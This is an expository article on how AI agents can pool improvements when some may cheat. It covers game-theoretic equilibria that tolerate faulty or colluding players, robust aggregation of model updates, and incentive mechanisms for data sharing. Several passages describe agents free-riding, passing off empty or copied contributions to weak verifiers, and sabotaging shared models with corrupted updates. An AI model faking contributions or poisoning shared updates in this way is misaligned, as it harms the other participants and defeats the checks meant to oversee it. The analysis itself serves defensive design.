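# Cooperative self-improvement among AI agents when some may cheat: equilibria, incentives and evidence

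## How AI agents improve one another, and why cheating can pay

Cooperative self-improvement is a process in which AI agents raise their own abilities by using what other agents contribute, and contribute in return. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent can also improve alone, by training on its own successful attempts or keeping notes for later tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "collective evolution" for much the same process, in which a population of agents share knowledge, compete for resources and change under one another's influence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built an agent that improves a piece of code by running its own experiments. He said the next step is "to emulate a research community" rather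 than a single student (Fortune, 2026).

Once one agent has spent the time and computing power to find an improvement, others can copy it with very little of either, so a group that pools its improvements can leave every member better off. But an agent can also take improvements without contributing any, which spares it the work and still gives it the benefit. The questions are why agents that would all gain from pooling might fail to do it, and what rules could make honest contribution the best choice for each of them. A contribution is honest in this sense if it is what its contributor claims it is and it helps the agents that use it.

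### Three channels of sharing

Agents can share changes to a model itself. A language model's abilities lie in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Separate computers can each work out an adjustment and combine the results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained this way over the internet, with no approved list of participants. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps on its own share of the text, then uploaded the resulting change in the parameters, compressed more than 146-fold. Every participant downloaded the accepted changes, averaged them and applied the average, so all began the next round with the same model. The final model scored about the same as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023.

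At least 70 participants took part. In an average round, 24.4 of them submitted an update. A scoring system called Gauntlet ranked the submissions and filtered out suspected copies, and 16.9 updates went into the model. The organisers capped each round at 20 updates and deliberately kept a few participants in reserve, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure cheating. They expected each participant to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors and run them for 20 minutes a round. Screening was needed because anyone who could pass off another participant's update as their own would have avoided nearly all of that expense.

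Solved tasks are a second kind of contribution. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program marks each attempt, and training shifts the model toward the ones that earned a reward. The attempts are plain text, so a different model can learn from them too. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Gensyn, tested this with eight copies of a small model. In each round, each model trained on eight sets of attempts, one set per question. With no sharing, the eight models earned a total reward of about 562 over the whole run. The total rose to 854 when each model took two of its eight sets from the others, and to 1,093 when it took four, 94% more than with no sharing. When each took six, the total fell to 946, and the models' scores swung up and down as they learned and forgot.

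Amico and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because strong models absorbed the answers of weaker ones, and because the common pool got worse when every model drew much from it and put little in. The experimenters fixed each model's ratio of taking to giving, so the experiment shows how under-contribution affects a pool, but not whether agents would under-contribute if they could. The 94% also somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing, because models that shared could discard uninformative attempts and pick from the rest, while isolated models could not. In a public trial with thousands of volunteers' machines, one small model did better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds, while a slightly stronger one did about equally well either way. Gensyn rewards participation in the public network, *RL Swarm*, with points and a place on a leaderboard.

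The third channel is written instructions or research results. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a central program to read the logs of different users' agents, look for steps that repeatedly failed or succeeded, and rewrite the instruction files ("skills") that all the agents consult. Each night the system ran the old and new versions side by side and released the new one only if it did better. This was a simulation with eight users over six days, so it is weak evidence of how well sharing skills this way would work among strangers.

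AI agents run by strangers already share research results on EinsteinArena, a public website for open mathematical problems. A program scores every submission, a leaderboard ranks the agents, and anyone's agent can download the best solutions so far and join a discussion of each problem. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, the site had produced 11 results that beat all earlier ones. One was for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The best arrangement known before then had 593 spheres. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 that almost worked, and another shrank the remaining overlaps. The second agent then noticed that most of the inner products between pairs of sphere positions,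 numbers that reflect the angle between the two, were close to integers such as −2, 0 or 1. Making those values exact gave a valid solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to reach 604 spheres.

That advance required one agent to publish work that helped another overtake it on the leaderboard, a tension that Bianchi and colleagues point out. An agent that cared only about its rank would have had reason to keep its nearly successful work private until it had finished. It is less clear how much sharing work adds. In an earlier, more controlled test, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) let automated research groups post reports to a common archive while they looked for better ways to prompt a model on mathematics problems. Three groups that read one another's reports raised accuracy by 13.7% over the starting point, against 11.4% for a single group building on its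 own earlier reports. The three groups took less time but used more computing power, so the modest difference cannot be attributed entirely to sharing.

### Obedient, rational and malicious participants

Computer scientists met the same problem two decades ago in services that ordinary users' machines run for one another. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, studied a backup service in which members store copies of each other's files and no central authority controls the machines. They sorted participants into three classes, whose initials give the BAR model its name:

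- Byzantine participants may do anything at all, whatever it costs them. The word is computer science's usual term for arbitrary failure, and "malicious" is the plainer name, although the class also takes in machines that are merely broken or badly configured.
- Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when departing from it would pay. "Obedient" describes them better, since they need not care about anyone.
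- Rational participants depart from the protocol whenever that raises their own net benefit, and otherwise follow it.

A network has to plan for all three because a design that handles only faults or only self-interest fails when it meets the other. Traditional fault-tolerant systems treat every departure from the protocol as a fault and guarantee correct results as long as the faulty machines stay below some fraction of the total. Aiyer and colleagues object that no such limit is believable when *every* participant may gain by departing. Designs that assume pure self-interest can be disrupted by a single machine that is broken or indifferent to its own losses, because it can do something no self-interested machine would do. Obedient participants are helpful but can't be relied on, and the backup service is designed to work without any. It assumes that fewer than a third of its members are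 malicious and that the rest are rational.

AI agents can easily move from one class to another. An agent running the operator's software is obedient until its owner edits that software. This is presumably why the organisers of one training run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), verified each machine's software before admitting it to the pool, which 330 contributor nodes passed through in 40 days. Whether an agent counts as rational or malicious depends partly on what the designer knows. Aiyer and colleagues classify as malicious any participant that pursues a goal the designer did not foresee, including one that values harm to others for its own sake. They also classify colluding groups as malicious, so their "rational" participant always acts alone. They assume that a trusted authority controls who may join, which keeps one person from entering under many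 names. On EinsteinArena, by contrast, a new agent can join by solving a small computational puzzle, without having to say who runs it.

### A network of ten agents

We can use game theory to say precisely when honesty will last. A *game* lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's *payoff* from every combination of actions, which is a number that sums up everything the player gains and loses. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the others' actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is making a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own action.

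In a hypothetical network of ten agents, each decides whether to make an honest contribution. Contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 4, for instance because it uses computing power, and raises the payoff of all ten agents, including the contributor, by 1 each. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. If nobody contributes, each gets 0. If nine contribute and one does not, the free rider gets 9 and each contributor gets 9 − 4 = 5.

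If *k* of the other nine agents contribute, an agent gets (*k* + 1) − 4 = *k* − 3 by contributing and *k* by not contributing.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 3 in every row, because an agent that contributes gives up 4 units and gets back only 1 of the 10 units of benefit it creates. Everyone contributing is therefore not an equilibrium, since any one agent could raise its payoff from 6 to 9 by stopping. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes and everybody gets 0, although all ten would prefer 6.

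With two players, a game like this is called the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With many players, it is usually called a *public goods* game. Many can use a public good at once without using it up, and nobody can exclude those who did not help provide it. Within the network, a shared improvement fits this description well.

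None of this requires ill will or a badly made agent. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a system can match its specification perfectly, including its values, and still make matters worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it. In their invented example, rival booking agents reserve tables they may not need, the restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables. The ten agents are in the same position if each loyally serves its own owner. The argument has less force for agents that give weight to one another's payoffs. An agent that valued the group's total payoff as its own would contribute, because each contribution adds 10 units of benefit at a cost of 4.

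Now suppose one of the ten agents is a saboteur. It contributes nothing useful and reduces every other agent's payoff by 2, perhaps by passing off a corrupted update as a good one. The saboteur gains nothing from this damage. If the other nine all contribute, each gets 9 − 4 − 2 = 3. Each loses the 1 unit the saboteur would have supplied, as it would with a free rider, plus the 2 units of damage. With two saboteurs, the eight honest agents each get 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. With three, the seven honest agents each get −3 and would do better to leave.

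### Rules that change the payoffs

An operator (the server, company or protocol that runs the network) can try to fix this by choosing a *mechanism*, a set of rules that turns what agents do or report into outcomes and payments. Suppose the operator charges each of the ten agents an entry fee of 4 and pays 4 for every contribution it receives. An agent that contributes alongside the nine others still gets 6, because the fee and the reward cancel out. An agent that does not contribute while the other nine do gets 5 instead of 9, because it still pays the fee. The reward exceeds the shortfall of 3 in the table, so each agent now does better by contributing, whatever the others do.

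Economists judge such a scheme by three conditions. It is *incentive compatible* if honesty is each agent's best choice under the equilibrium's assumptions about the others. It satisfies *voluntary participation* if agents do at least as well inside as outside. Aiyer and colleagues treat this as essential, because rational participants that get no net benefit will stay away. It has *budget balance* if the money coming in covers the money going out. The example meets all three conditions when all ten agents contribute. Members then get 6 and outsiders 0, and the operator takes in 40 and pays out 40.

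Even if every agent is rational, they may all stay out of the network. If outsiders receive none of the benefits, an agent that joins an empty network gives up 4 for the work and 4 to enter, and gets back the reward of 4 and its own benefit of 1, for a net loss of 3. Nobody joining is therefore an equilibrium, as is everybody joining. Trivedi and colleagues stress that situations of this kind usually have several stable outcomes, some far worse than others, and that agents may settle in a bad one.

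The other, more serious weakness is that the scheme pays for contributions *received*, and an agent might send an empty file that takes no work to make. If the operator cannot tell the difference, the faker pays 4, collects 4 and benefits from the work of nine others, for a payoff of 9 against 6 for an honest agent, which restores the gap of 3. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier, which is the test, reviewer or program that decides whether to accept a contribution. Verifiers can be very weak. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied EvoMap, an exchange where agents earn credits for publishing instructions, and found that over 84% of approved entries had passed with empty tests. The fee also does not deter a saboteur that is willing to pay it.

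Proofs, experiments and data from operating networks can all help show whether better rules can close these gaps. A proof covers every strategy that its assumptions allow, including tricks nobody has thought of yet, but it cannot show that real agents fit those assumptions. Aiyer and colleagues insist on proofs because a designer who tests a system only against known attacks learns nothing about the others. Experiments show how actual models respond when a rule changes, but the experimenter picks the agents and the stakes. Networks already in operation have real rewards and participants nobody selected, but causes are harder to separate there, and successful cheating may leave no trace in the records.

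## Equilibria that hold when some agents are malicious

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its action alone while the others keep to theirs. In a network open to strangers, several agents may change their actions together. Some may also act against their own payoffs, and the others will then have chosen their actions in response to behaviour that never occurs.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a small example of each problem. In one game, every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everybody gets nothing. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together. In the other game, players sit at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets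 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so collusion is not a threat. But a single player who leaves out of confusion or spite reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0.

### Definitions that allow for faults and coalitions

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) studies games in which up to *k* players may be faulty. A faulty player, like a malicious one in the BAR model, may act in any way and for any reason. The other players know *k*, but not who is faulty or what the faulty players will do.

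Let σ be a set of recommended strategies, one for each player. Write uᵢ(M→μ) for player i's payoff when the players in group M switch to some other strategies μ and everyone else follows σ. Then σ is a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium* if

uᵢ(M→μ) ≥ uᵢ(M→μ, i→a)

for every player i, every group M of at most *k* other players, every μ and every alternative a that is open to i. In words, following the recommendation is a best response whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do, as long as the remaining players follow it too. With *k* = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If there are *n* players and *k* = *n* − 1, following the recommendation is best whatever anybody else does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*.

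Even a dominant strategy may not give the designer the intended result. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so it remains optimal however many other bidders are faulty. But a faulty bidder who bids more than anyone's true value wins, and the good does not go to the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to stay acceptable when up to *k* players depart from the equilibrium.

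His main theorem identifies goals that a designer can reach under both requirements. A *choice rule* lists the acceptable outcomes for each possible combination of the players' preferences. Rules of play that achieve it exist if there are at least three players, *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, and the choice rule meets two conditions:

- *No veto power*: if at least *n* − 1 players rank an outcome first, it is acceptable.
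- *k-monotonicity*: suppose outcome c is acceptable under one set of preferences but not under another. Then there is some alternative b, and a group of at least *k* + 1 players, such that everyone in the group ranked c at least as high as b under the first set, and at least one of them strictly prefers b under the second.

With ten players, the theorem covers up to three faulty ones. The monotonicity condition excludes choice rules that let too few players change the result. For example, suppose a rule accepts any outcome that some player ranks first, and one player ranks a first while two others rank b first. The rule then accepts a only because of one player's ranking, so it fails the condition if even one player might be faulty.

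Eliaz proves the theorem by constructing a mechanism in which each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome that fits them, and a whole number. Suppose there are ten players, of whom up to three are faulty. If at least seven agree on the preferences and the outcome, that outcome is chosen. If exactly six agree, their outcome stands unless the other four all propose the same alternative and, according to the preferences the six announced, none of the four would like it better. In all other cases, the player who announced the largest number chooses. Any four dissenters include at least one who is not faulty, and that player can gain from dissenting only if the preferences announced by the majority are false.

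This result is more useful as evidence that robust rules can exist than as a plan for building them. The players must know one another's preferences, which is a lot to expect of AI agents that belong to strangers. Eliaz also acknowledges that a mechanism built for *k* faults may fail if the correct limit is *k* − 1.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) treats collusion and harm separately. It uses *k* for the size of a colluding group and *t* for the number of agents whose aims are unknown, including malicious ones.

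- *k-resilience*: uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(C→φ) for every group C of at most *k* agents, every φ and every i *in* C. No member of a small enough group gains when the group departs together.
- *t-immunity*: uᵢ(T→τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every group T of at most *t* agents, every τ and every i *outside* T. Nothing that a small enough group does leaves the others worse off.
- *(k,t)-robustness*: σ is *t*-immune, and uᵢ(T→τ) ≥ uᵢ(T→τ, C→φ) for all such groups C and T with no member in common, and every i in C. Colluders gain nothing by departing, whatever the malicious agents are doing at the time.

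A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. The bargaining table example is *k*-resilient for every *k* but not even 1-immune. Eliaz's equilibrium requires only the last inequality, with the colluding group limited to one agent, and does not require immunity.

The first definition is strict, since an equilibrium fails it if even one member of the group gains. Abraham and colleagues chose it because one participant may control the rest, for example by hijacking their machines. The definition suits AI agents well, because one owner can run many of them and would not mind if some did worse.

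### Ten agents with a reward

The hypothetical network of ten agents shows how much these properties can differ. An honest contribution costs its maker 4 and gives every agent 1. Suppose an outside sponsor charges no entry fee and pays 4 for each contribution that passes an error-free check. The reward cancels the cost, so each agent's payoff equals the total number of contributions, whether or not it made one. If all ten contribute, each gets 10.

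An agent that stops contributing loses 1, whatever the others do. Contributing is therefore a dominant strategy, and the equilibrium tolerates any number of faulty agents. It is also resilient to every coalition. If three agents agree to stop contributing, for example, contributions drop to seven and each of the three gets 7 instead of 10.

If one agent is the saboteur from before, which contributes nothing useful and takes 2 from each of the others, the nine honest agents get 9 − 2 = 7 each. None of them has a reason to stop contributing, since an agent that stopped would get 6, but each has lost 3, so the equilibrium is not 1-immune. Each further saboteur costs every honest agent another 3, so the payoff falls to 4 with two saboteurs, 1 with three and −2 with four. If agents can't leave, the honest ones will keep contributing however many saboteurs there are. If they can leave and get 0,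 they will do so once there are four saboteurs, so the equilibrium tolerates only three.

Payments can thus make honesty an agent's best choice without protecting honest agents from sabotage. The reward increases what an agent gains by being honest rather than cheating, but sabotage lowers its payoff equally in either case. A larger reward would compensate the victims without reducing the damage. To reduce the damage, an operator has to either deter sabotage, which cannot work on an agent that ignores losses to itself, or limit what one agent can do to another.

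### Replacing a trusted operator

The reward scheme also needs a trusted operator that checks contributions and pays what it owes. Game theorists call such a go-between a *mediator*. It collects private messages from the players and sends each player a reply computed from them. Halpern notes that (k,t)-robust equilibria do not exist in every game, but a mediator can make them possible. Agents that trust no single operator would have to get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves, if that is possible.

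Self-interested agents may not reveal what they hold. Suppose ten agents each have one piece of a secret, such as the key to a jointly trained model, and all ten pieces are needed to recover it. An agent that collects the other nine pieces and withholds its own is the only one to learn the secret. Abraham and colleagues deal with this by spreading the exchange over several rounds. In each round, the agents get new pieces, which combine to give the real secret with probability α and a recognisable blank otherwise. No agent can tell which it will get until it has all ten pieces, and if a piece is missing, everyone stops for good.

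Suppose an agent gets 6 if everyone learns the secret, 9 if only that agent does, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding a piece then gives it 9α on average, compared with 6 for continuing, so the agent gains nothing by cheating as long as α is at most 2/3. In the simplest version, the mediator deals out the pieces. The agents can replace the mediator with a joint cryptographic computation that produces the same pieces without revealing the secret to anyone early.

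How many agents this takes depends on the tools available. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, bring the conditions together for *n* agents, up to *k* colluders and up to *t* malicious agents:

| What the agents have besides private messages | Condition on *n* | Agents needed if *k* = *t* = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 | Exact |
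| Known payoffs and a punishment | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 | Exact |
| Broadcast | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 | Approximate |

A punishment is a way of acting that leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to *k* + *t* agents refuse to take part. In a sharing network, everyone might stop sharing. A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so a malicious agent cannot tell different agents different things. A public-key infrastructure ties each agent to a key that others can use to check its signature. "Approximate" means that an agent might still gain by departing from the equilibrium, but the designer can make the limit on that gain as small as desired.

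Ten agents with no tools can therefore tolerate three colluding or malicious agents in total, or up to nine if they have signatures and a key directory. For each of the first four rows, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern also proved that with fewer agents than the condition requires, at least one game has a mediator that the agents cannot replace. Particular games may still need fewer agents.

They concede that the last row moves trust from the mediator to whoever runs the key directory. The arithmetic also depends on an accurate count of the agents. An owner who can register a hundred agents under different names could alone exceed any of these limits.

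### Is a best response to every fault too much to ask?

All these results assume that communicating does not reduce an agent's utility. Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) argue in *Regret-freedom isn't free* that (k,t)-robustness is therefore unsuitable for most real cooperative services. They model such a service as a *communication game*, in which sending or receiving a message reduces an agent's utility, the sender gets no immediate benefit, and no agent can prove on its own that it sent a message. The service benefits agents and works despite up to *t* faults, but some agents must communicate to produce it. They proved that no such game has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, except trivial ones in which nobody gains anything.

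The proof starts from the fact that no agent can benefit unless some agent x sends a message to another agent z before receiving any. If z crashed at the start, x would have done better to send it nothing, because sending lowers x's payoff and no other agent could have noticed the omission. Robustness requires a strategy to be a best response to every possible fault, so a strategy that includes this message is not robust. Wong and colleagues compare this to car insurance, which wastes money if the car is never stolen. Buying it can still be sensible, but not if the decision has to be right in hindsight whatever happens.

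Knowing more about the faulty agents does not help much. If everyone knows who they are but not how they will act, an equilibrium requires the honest agents to cut them off entirely, and often does not exist even then. If everyone knows that the faulty agents will crash at the start but not which agents they are, there is still no equilibrium.

The argument does not apply to the ten-agent reward scheme because its operator can confirm each contribution and reward it at once. An agent in that scheme never regrets contributing, no matter how many others crash. The theorem applies most directly to networks where agents send work to one another without a trusted witness.

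For such networks, Wong and colleagues propose weaker standards. Agents might choose whatever gives them the best result in the worst case, or assign probabilities to different faults and maximise their average payoff. They test the worst-case standard on a repeated game in which an agent gets a benefit in any round when enough others contribute to it. Each agent contributes to every other agent that has never refused it, and stops altogether once more than *t* agents have refused. Suppose there are ten agents, at most one of them malicious, each agent needs contributions from eight others, and each round is worth 0.9 times the one before. By their formula, this strategy is an equilibrium if the benefit is at least about 20 times the cost of a message. That is slightly above the break-even point of 18 times, since an agent sends and receives 18 messages in a full round.

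Martin (2007) had already used the worst-case standard in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, and added a way to benefit from obedient agents without relying on them. The designer recommends one protocol and works out which departures by rational agents it can tolerate. In Martin's broadcast protocol, agents report whether their machines are busy, and idle machines take on more of the work. Rational agents may always claim to be busy, but the broadcast still succeeds, and any obedient agents that are idle reduce the work left for the rest.

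These weaker standards provide less certainty. An equilibrium for agents that plan for the worst may fail if the actual agents are optimistic, and an operator cannot easily tell what a stranger's agent expects.

In large networks, the strict standard may be less demanding than it looks if small gains are ignored. Gradwohl and Reingold, in *Fault tolerance in large games* (2014), show that many games with many players are fault tolerant without any special design. Gradwohl and Kalai, in *Large Games* (2021), explain the main results using *strategic sensitivity*, the most that one player's change of action can alter another player's payoff. If sensitivity is low enough, every Nash equilibrium tolerates faults in some fixed fraction of the players, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. In *anonymous* games, where payoffs depend on how many players choose each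 action and not on who chooses it, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the number of players.

The first result follows from simple arithmetic. If one player can alter another's payoff by at most δ, then *t* faulty players can lower the payoff from the equilibrium action by at most *t*δ and raise the payoff from an alternative by at most *t*δ. The payoff from the equilibrium action therefore stays within 2*t*δ of the best available. With 1,001 players, a δ of 1/1,000 and an ε of 0.1, an equilibrium can tolerate 50 faulty players.

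This does not contradict the theorem of Wong and colleagues. Their proof depends on an agent caring about the resources it saves by skipping a single message, and if messages use few resources, that saving falls below ε. People may well ignore gains that small, but an automated agent that makes the same choice millions of times has more reason to pursue them.

Fault tolerance protects bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the ten-agent network without rewards, holding back is best whatever the others do, so universal free riding tolerates any number of faults. A large population does not by itself make sensitivity low. If a contribution adds 1 to everybody's payoff and a saboteur subtracts 2, those effects are the same with ten agents or a thousand. Low sensitivity does limit harm as well as temptation, because *t* malicious agents can reduce each of the others' payoffs by at most *t*δ.

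### Limiting the damage from corrupted updates

An operator that combines model updates can choose how sensitive the result is to any one update. With a plain average, a single malicious machine can push the result arbitrarily far, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out.

They analyse two replacements. In each round, agents propose adjustments to the parameters, as in the training of Covenant-72B. For each parameter, a server then takes either the median of the proposed adjustments or their *trimmed mean*, which is the average after removing a fixed share of the highest and lowest values.

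Suppose nine honest agents propose adjustments of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4 for one parameter, with a mean of 1.0. A saboteur then sends −100, which drags the mean of all ten down to −9.1. The median of the ten is 0.95, and so is the mean after removing the highest and lowest values.

The saboteur has still shifted the result by 0.05, and sending 0.5, which looks like an ordinary update, would have shifted it just as far. With three saboteurs sending low values and seven honest agents proposing 0.7 to 1.3, the median falls to 0.85. Once half the agents are saboteurs, they can move the median as far as they like.

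More honest agents do not remove this error if the share of saboteurs stays the same. Say that *m* agents each have *s* training examples from the same source, and that a fraction α of the agents are malicious. Yin and colleagues show that, for a well-behaved class of learning problems (those with "strongly convex" losses, which have a single lowest point), no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

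α/√*s* + 1/√(*sm*)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, and it shrinks as agents join because their random errors cancel out. The first does not depend on *m* at all. Honest agents differ from one another by about 1/√*s* because each has seen a limited sample, and malicious agents can hide a consistent bias inside those differences.

With 10,000 examples per agent and 100 agents, a tenth of them malicious, both terms equal 0.001. With 10,000 agents, the second term falls to 0.0001 but the first is still 0.001. The operator can reduce the first term only by admitting a smaller share of malicious agents or getting more data from each agent. The trimmed mean achieves the best possible rate for these problems, and so does the median unless the agents greatly outnumber the examples each one has.

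These guarantees are much weaker for large models. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives bounds on the error in the combined update. The part due to malicious agents grows with √*d* for the median and with *d* for the trimmed mean, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, √*d* is about 268,000. Bounds this loose guarantee little, although real errors could be far smaller.

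The analysis also assumes that all honest agents draw their examples from the same source. If agents have different specialities, an unusual update may be the most useful one, and a median would discard it along with the malicious ones. Both methods also work only on numbers. A server cannot take the median of ten instruction files or ten mathematical proofs, so a verifier has to accept or reject each one whole.

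## Free riding and faked contributions

Limiting the damage from corrupted updates does not give agents a reason to contribute good ones. In the ten-agent network, each agent did either a fixed amount of work or none. Real agents can also do a little less than the others, or send something that only looks like work, without wishing to harm the network.

### Access that depends on contribution

Researchers have studied how much agents contribute mainly in *federated learning*, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train a joint model on data that each of them holds. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, give an agent that works alone the payoff

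a(m) − cm

where m is the number of data points it collects, a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on them, and c is the cost of collecting one. Each extra point raises accuracy by less than the one before. The agent therefore stops when one more point would raise accuracy by only c.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent's accuracy is a constant minus 2√(k/m), where k measures how hard the problem is and m is the number of points the agent collects. If the constant is 0.95, k = 1 and each point has a cost of c = 0.001, an agent working alone collects 100 points. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its total cost is 0.1, so its payoff is 0.65.

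When ten such agents pool their data and a server gives everyone the model trained on all of it, they collect no more in total than one agent would have collected alone. Once the pool holds 100 points, another point would raise its collector's accuracy by less than it costs to collect, so nobody adds one. If a single agent collects all the data, it gets 0.65 and the other nine get 0.75. When collection costs differ, only the agent with the lowest cost contributes. If the problem is too hard for any agent to attempt alone, nobody contributes, although this is where pooling would help most.

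Karimireddy and colleagues restore the incentive by making the accuracy of each agent's model depend on its contribution. The server can supply a worse model, for instance by training on only part of the data. Under their rule, an agent that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that amount, each further point raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than c, so the agent keeps collecting until it qualifies for the full model. In the example, each agent contributes about 261 points and the accuracy rises to 0.91. No agent ends up with a degraded model, because the threat of one is enough to make them all contribute.

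The agents gain nothing from this rule. After subtracting 0.26 for collecting its data, each is left with 0.65, the same as if it had worked alone. The rule is designed to collect as much data as possible, and Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the benefit goes to the people who use the model. Agents that want the model for themselves would do best as a group if each collected about 46 points, for a payoff of 0.81. The server would achieve this by giving the full model only to agents that contribute at least 46 points. An agent below that threshold would get a model trained on its own data, for a payoff of at most 0.65.

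Both rules require the server to know how much it costs each agent to collect data. Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a version for unknown costs, but the server has to give something up to get truthful reports. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) examines schemes in which agents report how willing they are to collect data. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the operator enforces the resulting contributions. Otherwise, an agent can understate its willingness to make others collect more, then collect more itself than its report implied.

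A bigger obstacle for many networks is that the server must be able to withhold the result. Open networks such as EinsteinArena and the one that trained Covenant-72B cannot, so they have to reward contributors in some other way. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that all data points are equally good and that nobody fabricates any.

### How much each agent gives, and who joins

Some agents need only a certain accuracy and gain nothing from a better model. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) calls a division of the work *stable* if every agent reaches its target accuracy and none could contribute less and still reach it. A stable division exists if accuracy responds smoothly enough to contributions, but may not exist otherwise. Suppose each of three agents either contributes its data or does not, and A's data would satisfy A and B, B's would satisfy B and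 C, and C's would satisfy C and A. At least two must contribute to satisfy all three, but then at least one contributor already gets what it needs from another and can stop.

Stable divisions can also be wasteful. If one agent's data overlaps with everybody else's, the group needs the least data when that agent does much of the collecting. But that agent can easily reach its own target with the others' data, so it has no reason to collect that much, and the others have to collect far more in total. Blum and colleagues prove that with *k* agents, even the best stable division can require more data than the most efficient division by a factor proportional to √*k*. For 100 agents, that factor is about ten, ignoring constants.

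They also tested how far federated averaging, a common training method in which all agents contribute at the same rate, is from stability. Four agents each had 1,600 training examples of handwritten characters and aimed for 70% accuracy. An agent that used only a quarter of its data still reached its target 94% of the time under federated averaging, compared with 45% under a method that shifts work towards agents that have not yet reached their targets. Agents would therefore have benefited from free riding under the standard method, and a fairer division of work made it much less attractive without any fines.

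Agents may also stay out because joining would give them a worse model. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, fix the amount of data that each agent has and work out which groups would form. Each agent wants to estimate its own quantity, such as the effect of a treatment on its own hospital's patients. Averaging its estimate with others cancels out noise, but also pulls the estimate towards values that are right for somebody else. If *M* agents have *n* data points each, the expected squared error of each one is

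μ/(*Mn*) + σ²(*M* − 1)/*M*

where μ is the noise in a single data point and σ² is the variation in the true values between agents. A larger group reduces this error if *n* is below μ/σ² and increases it if *n* is above.

With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 10 data points. Three agents with 5 points each work together because this reduces their error from 2 to 1.33. If they each have 25 points, they work alone, since working together would raise their error from 0.4 to 0.8. If two agents have 5 points and the third has 25, the two small agents form a pair and the large one works alone.

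This obstacle disappears if each agent can choose how much weight to give every other agent's estimate. Agents can then ignore estimates that do not help them, so each does best in one group that includes everybody. An operator that distributes a single model to agents with different specialities does not give them this choice. It may therefore lose honest members, and fining them for leaving would not make the model more useful to them.

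### Paying for quality

If only the agents know how good their data is, even honest ones may leave one after another. An agent with better data than the rest has little to gain from pooling it. When it leaves, the average quality falls, which gives the next-best agent a reason to leave too. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* analyses a setting where, in any equilibrium in which agents do not choose at random, either only the agent with the worst data remains or none does. Payments can make full participation an equilibrium again, and probabilistic checks of data quality can do so with high probability.

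Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, propose an auction in which better data earns more. Each provider reports what it would cost to share its data. The operator gives the data a quality score between 0 and 1 and estimates how much it would improve the model. It then divides the reported cost by the product of those two numbers, and buys from the providers with the lowest results until their reported costs use up its budget. Each winner receives the highest cost it could have reported and still won. (The printed formula gives the lowest, but the argument needs the highest.)

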